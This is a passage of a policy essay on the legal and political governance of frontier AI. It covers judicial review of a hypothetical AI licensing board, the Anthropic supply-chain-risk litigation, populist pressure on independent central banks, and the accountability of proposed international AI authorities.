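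It is hard to say how much *Loper Bright* weakened agencies in 2024. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker examined more than 1,500 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017). Agencies won about 77% of the time when the court applied *Chevron* and about 39% when it decided without deference. That gap probably overstates the effect of deference, because judges who disliked an agency's reading could find a reason not to apply *Chevron*. Cary Coglianese and Daniel Walters argue in *The Great Unsettling* (2025) that forecasts of *Loper Bright*'s effects tend to reflect what the forecaster already believed.

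### A halted training run

Suppose Congress lets the licensing board halt any training run that poses an "unreasonable risk of catastrophe". A developer is four months into a six-month run when the board tests a partly trained copy of the model. The copy shuts down a simulated power grid in 3 of 20 attempts, so the board orders the developer to stop the run.

The developer can sue over an order to halt, because the order costs it money. The company that rents it the computers probably can too. A hospital that hoped to use the finished model probably can't, because its loss is too speculative. People who support the halt have nothing to sue over, although a court might let them argue on the board's side.

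The judge would decide afresh whether the statute covers this situation. The developer might argue that a model on closed computers endangers nobody until its release, or that a two-day blackout is not a "catastrophe". The judge would also decide afresh any claim that the Constitution entitled the developer to a hearing before the order rather than after it.

"Unreasonable", by contrast, is the kind of flexible word that signals discretion. The judge would normally let the board conclude that 3 successes in 20 are too many. But she would expect the board to explain why the simulated grid resembles a real one, and to answer the developer's offer to continue under tighter isolation. If the board had ignored that offer, she could set the order aside. The board could then consider the offer, write a better explanation and halt the run again.

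Timing may matter more than any of this. A fast appeal can take 200 days, and an ordinary one often takes about a year. Suppose the developer needs two more months to finish training. If the judge suspends the halt while the case continues, a later win for the board will come too late to stop it. If the halt stays in place and the idle data centre costs $3 million a day, the developer will have lost $600 million by day 200, and its model may be out of date. The early ruling on whether to suspend the halt could therefore settle most of the dispute before the judge has studied the full evidence. Congress could give the court a short deadline. It could also require the developer to save a copy of the half-trained model, so that training could resume where it stopped.

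### Deference at the frontiers of science

The board's lawyers would certainly cite *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful, although no permanent burial site existed. An environmental group sued and won in an appeals court, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a court "must generally be at its most deferential". The commission had helped its case by openly discussing the uncertainty and making cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation.

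Predictions about frontier AI fit that description well. But the commission's assumption made reactors easier to license, so the losing side was asking for more caution. The same deference would protect a licensing board that was too lax.

More recent cases are mixed. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to cut ozone pollution that drifts between states. The plan was designed for 23 states, but courts had put the underlying decisions on hold in 12 of them. The justices voted five to four to block the plan temporarily, because the agency had probably not explained well enough why its cost calculations still worked with fewer states. Justice Barrett dissented, writing that the calculations did not appear to depend on the number of states. An AI board that set a danger threshold using tests from five developers might face the same complaint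 if two of those developers later won exemptions.

A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court criticized a lower court for demanding too much of an agency's environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah. All eight participating justices sided with the agency. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges owe "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about how much to study. But the law in that case only requires agencies to study environmental effects, so the decision is a weaker precedent for deferring to an order that shuts down a company's project.

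The three cases can be reconciled if judges defer to agencies' technical judgements but rule against agencies that don't explain their decisions. But a judge who dislikes a decision can usually find something the agency failed to explain, so this rule gives the board limited reassurance.

A further obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before making a decision of vast economic and political importance. A statute that plainly gave the board power over training runs would probably satisfy the doctrine, but a cap on the whole industry's computing power would be vulnerable to challenge if the board relied on a vague clause about "necessary measures".

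### Anthropic against the Defense Department

Two courts have reviewed an executive decision about a frontier AI company, and they reached opposite results. The Defense Department had used the company's model, Claude, under a policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department began to insist on "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without restrictions.

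Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California heard the challenge to the designation under that law and to the wider bans. She issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*), and her final ruling on 27 August sided almost entirely with Anthropic.

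Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo warned of backdoors, but the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the department has installed it. The record contained no discussion of less drastic measures, although the statute requires the secretary to find that none is reasonably available. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic's chief executive about contract language and said they were "very close". Lin concluded that the designation broke the statute and was arbitrary, and that the government had denied the company a fair process and punished it for its speech. But she accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

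The other law, from 2018, sends all challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the exclusion. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The judges interpreted these words for themselves and decided that they require no bad motive. They said the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. So a court that owes an agency no deference on the law may still agree with it, and these judges thought the agency was owed "more deference" on assessments of national security.

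In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the statute as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion and thought it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

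The different wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagreed about free speech. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department kept giving it work, including part of a $200 million award in July 2025. The department acted only when the contract talks failed. That timeline is good evidence that the failed talks set off the exclusion, but it doesn't explain why contractors had to stop buying Claude for work unrelated to the military. That ban was before Lin but not the appeals court.

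Outside opinion is also divided. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, agrees with Lin that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review, but thinks she gave too little weight to the military's need for a reliable supplier. Foretek (2026) reports in *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* that nearly 150 former judges sided with Anthropic and argued that courts should not defer simply because the executive invokes national security.

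On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It complained in its petition that an American company had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. By then, the exclusion under the 2018 law had lasted more than eight months.

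The litigation is imperfect evidence of how courts would check a licensing board, because a government has more freedom when choosing its own suppliers than when banning a product for everyone. But it shows that a lawsuit can force officials to explain themselves, since Anthropic saw the department's internal determination only after it sued.

### Where judicial review is weak

Secrecy can keep the decisive evidence out of open court. A judge may read classified files in private, but a developer cannot rebut a test result it has never seen. Wilf-Townsend expects the executive branch will often find it easy to declare a model unfit for release in a way that is "essentially unreviewable". Congress has made this easier by exempting most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company that challenged an order like the one against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have to rely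 mainly on constitutional claims or on showing that officials had plainly exceeded their powers.

Urgency also weakens procedural protections. The 2018 law normally requires notice before an exclusion but lets the secretary delay the notice for an urgent national security interest. Anthropic received the supporting materials on 19 March, 16 days after the determination, and in June Hegseth refused to reconsider. The appeals court held that any mistake over timing was harmless because the company had eventually been able to object and its objections had been rejected. On that reasoning, an agency risks very little by acting before it hears objections, as long as it later stands by its decision. When the same court refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed one company's financial losses against judicial management of military technology "during an active military conflict".

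Judges may also side with the government because they find AI hard to understand. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that its unpredictability helped justify the department's fears. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If courts accepted unpredictability alone as a justification, the licensing board could halt any training run.

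Members of the public would find it much harder to sue than the companies would. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury of her own. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a group of doctors could not challenge looser federal rules for an abortion drug, because the rules did not require the doctors to do anything and they could not show that the rules would harm them. Suppose the board approves a model that adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster killing a million Americans. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but the added risk to any one person is about 3 in a million, which a judge might well dismiss as speculative.

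Decisions not to act are even harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs for executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. If developers need a licence, a court can at least examine the board's decision to approve a training run and the file behind it. But if developers may train whatever the board does not forbid, the board can allow a run by doing nothing, which leaves a court almost nothing to review. Congress could let anyone petition the board to halt a run and require the board to answer in writing within a few weeks. Courts sometimes review such answers, though leniently, and the petitioner would still have to show an injury.

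Together, these rules push the board towards leniency, because a rich company can sue over a strict decision, while usually nobody sues over a lax one. Fear of public blame after a disaster pushes the other way, but there is no particular reason to expect the two pressures to balance.

### Unelected judges

Critics of an insulated board may feel that judicial review only adds a second set of unelected officials, who serve for life and know less about AI than the first. *Loper Bright* strengthens their complaint because it ended *Chevron* deference. One of the original reasons for that deference was that agencies answer to an elected president and judges do not. *Slaughter* has since strengthened that reason by giving presidents more control over the agencies.

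That reason was always weaker for a board the president could not control. If neither the board nor the court answers to voters, it makes sense to let the court decide how much power Congress gave the board, since the board has an interest in the answer. Judges also have to wait for someone to sue, and they cannot license a model or run one. If Congress dislikes how they read a statute, it can pass a clearer one, although it cannot overturn a constitutional ruling that way.

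Judges bring their own views to unclear laws. Trump appointed both judges in the majority against Anthropic, but a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who would have ruled the other way. Supporters of an AGI authority could reasonably worry that its powers would depend on which three judges heard the case.

Courts also should not overrule the board for striking the wrong balance between safety and medicine. If the board follows every procedure and carefully explains its decision to halt a promising drug-discovery model, a judge should uphold the order even if she and most of the country think it foolish. Voters who want that model would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

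## Public backlash against rule by experts

Voters who dislike an insulated board and cannot get Congress to overrule it may turn to a politician who promises to get rid of it. Critics of insulation fear a sequence of four steps:

1. A government hands a contested matter to experts.
2. People who lose from the experts' decisions find that no election can change them.
3. A politician campaigns against the body.
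4. Once in office, the politician removes the body's insulation or ignores it.

All four steps have happened somewhere. The evidence that each leads to the next is weaker.

### Technocracy, populism and parties

Technocracy is rule in the name of expertise, and populism is rule in the name of a single popular will. Caramani (2017) argues in *Will vs. Reason* that the two are alike in rejecting competition between parties. Under party government, rival parties offer different ideas of what is good for the country, and the losers can try again at the next election. Populists and technocrats both believe that a country has one common interest that can be discovered, which leaves little role for an opposition. Populists look for that interest in the will of the people, as their leader expresses it, while technocrats expect experts to work it out.

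Populists and technocrats criticize political parties for nearly opposite reasons. Populists accuse parties of losing touch with voters, while technocrats accuse them of following every opinion poll and neglecting the long term.

Caramani describes pure types, and the licensing board would be a mixture. His technocrats choose society's goals as well as the means of achieving them. The board would fit that description if it decided for itself how many useful models to block for the sake of safety, but mostly would not if it applied a ratio set by Congress.

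Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti make a similar argument in *Populism and Technocracy*, with examples of populists and technocrats using each other to justify themselves. Marine Le Pen campaigned in France against "European technocracy". Mario Monti, a former Italian prime minister, and Sylvie Goulard, a member of the European Parliament, blamed Europe's crisis on the short-termism of populists and called for a better mix of expertise and democracy. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti's later book, *Technopopulism*, rejects the idea that the right amount of one can balance the other. If they are right, an insulated board is a poor remedy for a populist president, because it would give him an opponent to campaign against and would not make the parties offer voters a choice about AI.

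### Whether people mind experts deciding

Most people do not seem to resent experts as such. In a 2017 experiment, 7,357 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania each chose between two randomly assembled ways of making a policy. They were 9 percentage points more likely to pick a process if independent experts, rather than the national government, designed the policy. They were also 9 points more likely to pick it if experts, rather than a parliamentary committee, carried the policy out. Whether experts or parliament made the final decision had no significant effect, though a referendum was about 5 points more popular than a parliamentary vote.

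The results varied by subject. On climate change, experts had an 18-point advantage in both designing and carrying out policy, and they were 7.5 points more popular than parliament even for making the final decision. On security and counter-terrorism, people preferred experts for designing and carrying out policy but not for making the final decision. Licensing frontier AI involves both a technical hazard and national security, so either result might apply.

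The experiment probably overstates support for experts. "Independent experts" is an appealing label, and no participant had just lost a job or a medicine because of an expert decision. *Parliament, people or technocrats* argues that people's wish to take decisions away from parliament depends partly on how far their own preferences are from current policy and from the experts' positions. If so, some support for a board would come from people who expected it to agree with them, and that support might disappear after a few decisions.

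Public acceptance of expert involvement also depends on who the experts are. In early 2025, 2,546 people in Finland judged invented policy proposals. They often thought a proposal more legitimate if it came from university researchers than if the government made it alone, but a think tank's involvement made little difference. The effect also depended on the issue and on whether people liked the outcome. A licensing board recruited largely from AI companies might therefore gain less legitimacy than one recruited from universities. In a separate experiment in Italy, people most wanted to decide by referendum, but they also liked parliament to consult experts before voting.

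These results give little support to the idea that delegation by itself provokes a backlash. They are more encouraging for a body that tests and advises than for one that makes the final decisions.

### Whether elections can change anything

An election can change an independent body if the winners are willing to pass a law. New Zealand's central bank was the first to adopt an explicit inflation target as its main goal. *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (Binder 2024) recounts how Parliament replaced that target with two goals in 2018 and moved decisions from a single governor to a committee that included a Treasury representative. New Zealand First, a party with populist tendencies, strongly influenced the change. Voters' representatives had changed the purpose of an independent body, and the US Congress did much the same to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2024.

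Voters who want to do this for AI need a party that offers it. In September 2026, Pantazi reported that Democrats were increasingly calling for intervention but had not agreed on an agenda. Bernie Sanders wanted a pause, while Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for strict safety standards and public oversight. If neither party tells voters how strict a board should be, people who dislike its decisions have no obvious way to vote against them, even though Congress can still act.

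### How politicians attack central banks

Central banks provide most of the evidence on political attacks. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021) used analysts' regular country reports to record whether governments were pressing 118 central banks in each quarter from 2010 to 2018, and whether the banks resisted or gave in. About 10% of the banks faced reported pressure in an average year, and 39% faced it at least once in data that ran into 2019. If AI boards came under pressure at the same rate, about two in five would face it within roughly one member's ten-year term. The true figure for central banks is probably higher, because analysts cannot report threats they never hear about.

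The pressure is lopsided. In over 90% of cases, according to Binder, the government wanted easier monetary policy, which usually means lower interest rates.

Studies differ on which governments are most likely to pressure their central banks. Binder found that a nationalist leader or ruling party was the strongest predictor. Pressure was also about twice as common under leaders whose speeches were populist, although that comparison covered only 32 central banks. Gavin and Manger (2023), in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, used machine learning to classify over 9,000 analysts' reports. They found that populist governments were more likely than others to press the central bank in public, and more likely to get lower interest rates. The effect on rates was modest, at 0.3 percentage points for the most populist governments, according to Central Banking's *Populists can pressure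 central banks to cut rates, paper finds*.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2025) find in *Ruling Party Personalism and Central Bank Independence* that governments are also more likely to press the central bank for easier policy the more personalist the ruling party is, meaning the more it exists to serve its leader's career. They scored ruling parties in democracies around the world on facts from before the leader took office, such as whether the leader had founded the party. As the score rose from the 10th percentile to the 90th, the chance of such pressure in a given quarter rose from 1% to 4%. When they took both personalism and populism into account, only personalism had a clear effect.

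This finding casts doubt on the third step of the feared sequence. If attacks depend on whether a leader's own party can restrain him, they may come even if the public is not angry with the experts. But Frantz and her colleagues did not measure public anger, so that could matter too. The finding also has exceptions. The researchers classify Argentina's Kirchner governments as populist but not personalist, yet President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner's attack on the country's central bank was one of the most thorough.

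### How insulation ends

In 2010 Kirchner's government began spending the central bank's excess reserves. The governor resigned, and a more compliant one replaced him. Binder recounts that in 2012 the government changed the bank's charter so that it could borrow more of the reserves, and added growth and financial stability to the bank's single goal of stable prices. The government thus carried out the last step of the sequence in full.

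From 2010 to 2012, only about 1.5% of central banks a year lost some of their legal independence. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, followed about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and found that legal independence tended to fall when populism rose within a country. The estimated fall was 4.6 percentage points on one index and 11.7 on another, so its size is very uncertain. Populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor early. Scheurer and her colleagues suggest that these governments may not need to, since pressure can be enough to change policy.

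Politicians who attack an independent body usually pressure it informally rather than change the law. Turkey's central bank ranked in about the top tenth for legal independence, yet it faced reported pressure in 60% of quarters and was among the banks that gave in most often. Across all the banks, Binder found almost no relationship between legal independence and how often governments applied pressure, though in lower-income countries, banks with more legal protection faced slightly less.

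Recent American dismissals do not follow the sequence closely either. A president can skip the third step if he thinks nobody will stop him. President Trump fired a nuclear regulator in 2025 with an email that gave no reason, and the firing does not appear to have resulted from a popular campaign against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### The "strong and smart" president

On 14 September 2026, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. According to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, it was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for AI safety rules. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had all called for slower development. Five days later, in the post announcing what became the Super Intelligence Force, Trump wrote that the government would "not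 in any way hinder or stifle" AI's growth and would use the existing courts against "BAD" behaviour.

The first post resembles populism as Caramani describes it, in that one leader acts for everyone, without parties or independent bodies in between. But it also makes a technocratic claim to rule, since the president's intelligence is supposed to qualify him. No AI board existed when he rejected the idea, so a board's insulation cannot have provoked him.

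Three days after the post, Gadinis wrote that Washington and the AI companies were wrong to treat it as an obstacle to a new agency. He read it as a warning about who would control that agency, and as a reason to have the standards written outside government, as they are in accounting. That would put the standards beyond a president's control, but it would not increase public support for the people who wrote them.

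Public opinion that week was not on Trump's side. Pantazi cites a New York Times-Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters in which 61% opposed building data centres to power AI, including 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll, 53% of respondents were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

These figures measure Americans' worry about AI, but not whom they would trust to govern it. Someone who opposes a data centre might want AI governed by a federal board, Congress, a state government or none of them. The evidence on Europeans is no more direct, because the seven-country experiment covered climate change, security, immigration, same-sex marriage and the economy, but not AI. Still, the polls suggest that an attack on the licensing board could come from either side. A president who wanted faster growth could call the board an obstacle, and an opponent could win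 votes by calling it too soft on the companies.

### A mandate first, or insulation first

Binder's data on central banks do not show that insulation provokes such attacks, since the best-protected banks face no more pressure than the others. The data therefore do not support the argument that, because insulation provokes attacks, an authority should win broad public support before it gets much protection. But most central banks now have a good deal of legal independence, so the data are little help in predicting what would happen to a body with none.

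Defenders of insulation argue instead that attacks show why officials need protection. They can point out that governments nearly always press for lower interest rates, as the theory of broken promises predicts, and that inflation tends to rise after an episode of pressure even when the central bank reportedly resists. This is good evidence that governments are tempted to push for lower rates, but much weaker evidence that legal protection works, since well-protected banks face about as much pressure as the others.

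Central banks seem to fare better when they have allies who can impose consequences for attacking them. Binder found less pressure on central banks in countries with strong checks and balances. Frantz and her colleagues found that personalist parties weakened central banks' legal independence where legislatures and courts were weak, but had no clear effect where those institutions were strong. Investors can be allies too. Gavin and Manger found that financial markets can deter populists from attacking a central bank, and Demiralp (2024) argues in *Silence is golden* that demands for low rates can backfire by unsettling exchange rates and inflation expectations.

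The licensing board could not count on investors to protect it as they protect a central bank. Bondholders dislike inflation, so they punish a government that bullies its central bank into cutting rates. If a president bullied the board into approving a profitable model, shares in the developer would probably rise. Markets might restrain a president who wanted a stricter board, but they would do little to stop one from making it more lenient.

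That leaves legislators as the board's most likely defenders, which is the best reason to seek a mandate first. If Congress created the board by a narrow vote, its opponents could move against it after the next election. Members of both parties would have some reason to defend the board if they had voted for its danger threshold. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, such political support is most of the protection an American board could have. That support would still be fragile, because legislators in a personalist party risk their careers by opposing their leader.

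Waiting for a mandate is risky because dangerous models may arrive before Congress agrees on anything. Congress could reduce that risk by creating the testing body straight away and adding the power to refuse licences once more people had accepted the idea. In the European experiments, people readily accepted experts who designed policies or advised parliament, and a testing body's role would go little further.

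## An international authority and the democratic deficit

A licensing board created by Congress could stop only developers subject to American law. A model trained in another country could still attack American hospitals, so governments might create a joint authority. That authority would be less directly accountable to each country's voters than a national board, a problem that scholars of the European Union (EU) call a democratic deficit.

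Part of the distance comes from a longer chain of delegation. American voters elect a president, who nominates a board member. For an international authority, voters would elect a government, the government would send a delegate to a council of states, the council would appoint a director, and the director would hire the staff who decide. If each link independently has an 80% chance of passing on what voters want, their wishes would reach the American board member 64% of the time and the international staff 41% of the time.

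The people affected also never vote together. French, Indian and American voters might all dislike the same director, but they vote at different times, for different parties and mostly on domestic issues. If a country's delegate loses a vote in the council, its citizens can replace their whole government and still live under the same policy.

Mistakes in the founding treaty would be hard to correct, because changing a treaty often takes the consent of every state that signed it. If each of 20 states independently has a 90% chance of accepting an amendment, the chance that all 20 accept it is only about 12%.

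### Dahl's scepticism

In *Can international organizations be democratic?*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1999) argued that international organizations are not democratic and that reform will probably never make them so. Citizens of democratic countries already struggle to control their own government's foreign policy, and he saw no reason to expect them to have more influence over decisions that many governments make together. He thought real public debate would require parties and candidates to compete for international office as they do at home, and he did not expect that to happen. He accepted that international bodies may be worth having anyway, but thought people should stop calling them democratic and should count the loss of popular control as a disadvantage.

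The loss of democratic control under an international authority depends on how much control voters would otherwise have. American and Chinese citizens currently have no say over laboratories in each other's countries. An international inspectorate would give each government a little influence over the other country's laboratories, even if it took away some influence at home.

### The European debate

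The EU has the most developed version of this problem, though its scholars disagree about whether it is a problem at all. Moravcsik (2002), in *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’*, argues that the EU does well compared with real democracies, and that its critics compare it with an ideal one that exists nowhere. At the time, its taxing power was capped at about 1.3% of the European economy, and it had no police or army and fewer employees than a modest European city. Everyday laws needed at least 74% of the weighted votes of national governments, and treaty changes required unanimity. Each government's representatives took instructions from ministers whom voters could remove.

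Moravcsik also thinks the EU looks undemocratic partly because of the jobs governments have given it. Most democracies also insulate central banking, competition cases and technical standards from electoral politics at home. The EU was not mainly responsible for any of the five issues that western European voters cared about most, which included health care, schools and taxes.

Giandomenico Majone, whose test for delegation separates efficiency from redistribution, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his contribution to *Democracy and Constitutionalism in the European Union* (Schmitter, Majone and Moravcsik 2000), he argues that keeping national sovereignty means accepting the deficit. Most Europeans wanted a common market but not a European state, so taxes, welfare and foreign policy stayed with national parliaments. He would control EU officials through procedures modelled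 on the American Administrative Procedure Act, with a general duty to give reasons, public comment and judicial review. Majone (2018) still considered the deficit "largely a pseudo-problem", though he no longer shared Moravcsik's optimism about the EU's future.

Follesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, accept that experts may make decisions that leave nobody worse off, and that EU policy may be fairly close to what the average European wants. But they argue that democracy requires a real contest over who leads and what the leaders do, and that good policy is no substitute. A kind ruler may govern well, but his subjects have no way to make sure that he continues to, or that his successor will.

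They add that people work out what they want partly by listening to rival parties. Voters may find an issue dull because no party has argued about it, so their indifference is weak evidence that they are content to leave it to officials. When no opposition offers a different policy within the system, people who dislike the policy tend to turn against the system itself. Follesdal and Hix see this in the parties that want to abolish the EU or rebuild it from scratch.

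Some of their evidence is out of date, because the directly elected European Parliament has had an equal say over most EU laws since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009. But the argument about contests does not depend on this, and it is stronger for AI. Moravcsik's defence relies on narrow tasks, small budgets and subjects that few voters care about. An authority that only inspected data centres might fit that description, but one that could halt or run a frontier model would not, and many Americans already worry about AI.

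The authority could hold the kind of contest Follesdal and Hix want without a world election. Candidates for director could publish how many safe models they would block to stop one dangerous one. National parliaments could then vote on which candidate their government's delegate should support, which would give domestic parties a policy to disagree about.

### The European Central Bank

Even Moravcsik has doubts about the European Central Bank (ECB), which he describes as more independent of political pressure than any known national central bank. Congress can change the Federal Reserve's goals by passing a law, but changing the ECB's goals takes a treaty amendment that every member state accepts. National leaders appoint the six members of its executive board to eight-year terms. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member before the term ends, and it can do so only at the bank's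 own request.

In March 2015 the European Central Bank began a programme of buying government bonds to raise inflation towards its target of just under 2%. By November 2019 the purchases had reached almost €2.1 trillion. A group of Germans complained to their country's Federal Constitutional Court that the bank had exceeded its powers. The German judges first referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2018 that the bank had not exceeded them.

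On 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court called the EU court's reasoning incomprehensible and said it was not bound by it. The German court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) explains that the ECB had pursued its inflation target without showing that it had weighed the side effects on savers, tenants, house prices and failing companies. The judges gave the ECB three months to show that the benefits justified the side effects, or Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part in the programme.

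The judges held that the German government and parliament had violated the complainants' right to vote by failing to challenge the bank. On this view, a vote for parliament loses some of its value if an international body can extend its own powers without parliament objecting.

Three days after the German ruling, the Court of Justice objected that only it could declare that an EU institution had broken EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. The ECB pointed to the 2018 ruling in its favour (OSW, 2020), but it also supplied documents explaining its decisions, which the German government and parliament reviewed. In April 2021 the German judges therefore dismissed two applications to enforce their ruling, according to Agence Europe's *German Constitutional Court rejects complaint against ‘quantitative easing’*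 (2021). The campaign group Bündnis Bürgerwille (2021) complained that most of the documents were secret and that even the judges had not seen them.

In June 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a case against Germany for breaching basic principles of EU law. It dropped the case in December, after the German government recognised the EU court's authority and promised to use every means it had to prevent another such ruling. Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well?*, welcomes the government's response as a complete disavowal of the judgment, but points out that a government has limited means of restraining its own constitutional court.

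The bank had to explain itself to elected politicians, but nobody outside it changed its policy. It probably explained itself because Germany is its largest member, and a court in a small country would have had much less leverage. The German judges also recognised that common rules would fall apart if every national court could reject EU decisions, but that EU bodies would decide the limits of their own power if none could. For an AGI authority, the first danger is more serious, because a single national court could defeat the purpose of an order to halt training by exempting one developer.

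### Accountability without elections

Grant and Keohane, whose definition of accountability includes the right to impose sanctions, list seven mechanisms that can restrain international bodies without a world election:

- hierarchical: superiors can remove subordinates
- supervisory: states or other institutions can oversee the organisation
- fiscal: funders can withhold money
- legal: courts can enforce its rules
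- market: customers and investors can go elsewhere
- peer: similar organisations can criticise it or refuse to cooperate
- reputational: bad publicity can cost it support

An inspectorate would face most of these checks, but an exclusive AGI project would have no competitor for customers to turn to and no peer able to judge its work. Governments that depended on its system might also hesitate to cut its budget.

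Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability to those who grant power from accountability to those affected by it. An authority could satisfy every member government while ignoring the rest of the world.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) sets conditions under which people have good reason to support an international authority even though it is not democratic. It must not persist in seriously violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that states could not otherwise get, and it must roughly keep to its own rules and goals. Democratic states must continue to consent to it, and it must release enough information for outsiders to challenge both its conduct and its aims. Buchanan and Keohane do not think government consent is enough by itself, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often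 consent under pressure.

An inspectorate could realistically meet these conditions, though it would have to keep some test results secret. Under the condition about democratic states, China's consent would add nothing to the authority's legitimacy, but without China the authority could not inspect one of the world's two leading AI industries.

### Three designs and one existing authority

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders proposed an inspectorate similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The new body would inspect AI projects above a certain size, require audits and restrict deployment, but individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

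Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) considers such a joint project for safety research, but warns that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them, and that companies might not share their models.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most far-reaching proposal, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a global ban on development by anyone else. The paper deliberately leaves aside whether such a ban is politically feasible.

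The table compares these designs with the European Commission, which already has powers over AI companies. The first two rows are based on the founding texts of the IAEA and CERN.

| Design | Who appoints its head | Who can dismiss the head | Who can leave | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | A board of 35 states, with the approval of the full membership | Presumably the board, which controls the director | Any member, by written notice | Refuse inspections, or complain through the United Nations |
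| Laboratory like CERN | A council of member states, by two-thirds | The same council, by two-thirds | Any member, after notice | Use published results or seek to join |
| Exclusive AGI project | Presumably the member states | Presumably the member states | Unsettled, but a state that left would face the ban | Obey the ban, resist it or bargain for a share |
| European Commission | National leaders propose a president, whom the European Parliament elects | Parliament, but only by dismissing the whole Commission | Any EU country, normally within two years | Sue in EU courts, or keep a model out of Europe |

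Formal rules about dismissal can mislead here too, because a director who is far from the reach of ordinary voters may still be exposed to one powerful government. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the international inspectorate for chemical weapons, two years after its members had unanimously re-elected him. Forty-eight states voted to dismiss him, seven voted against and 43 abstained. An international tribunal later ruled that the dismissal was unlawful.

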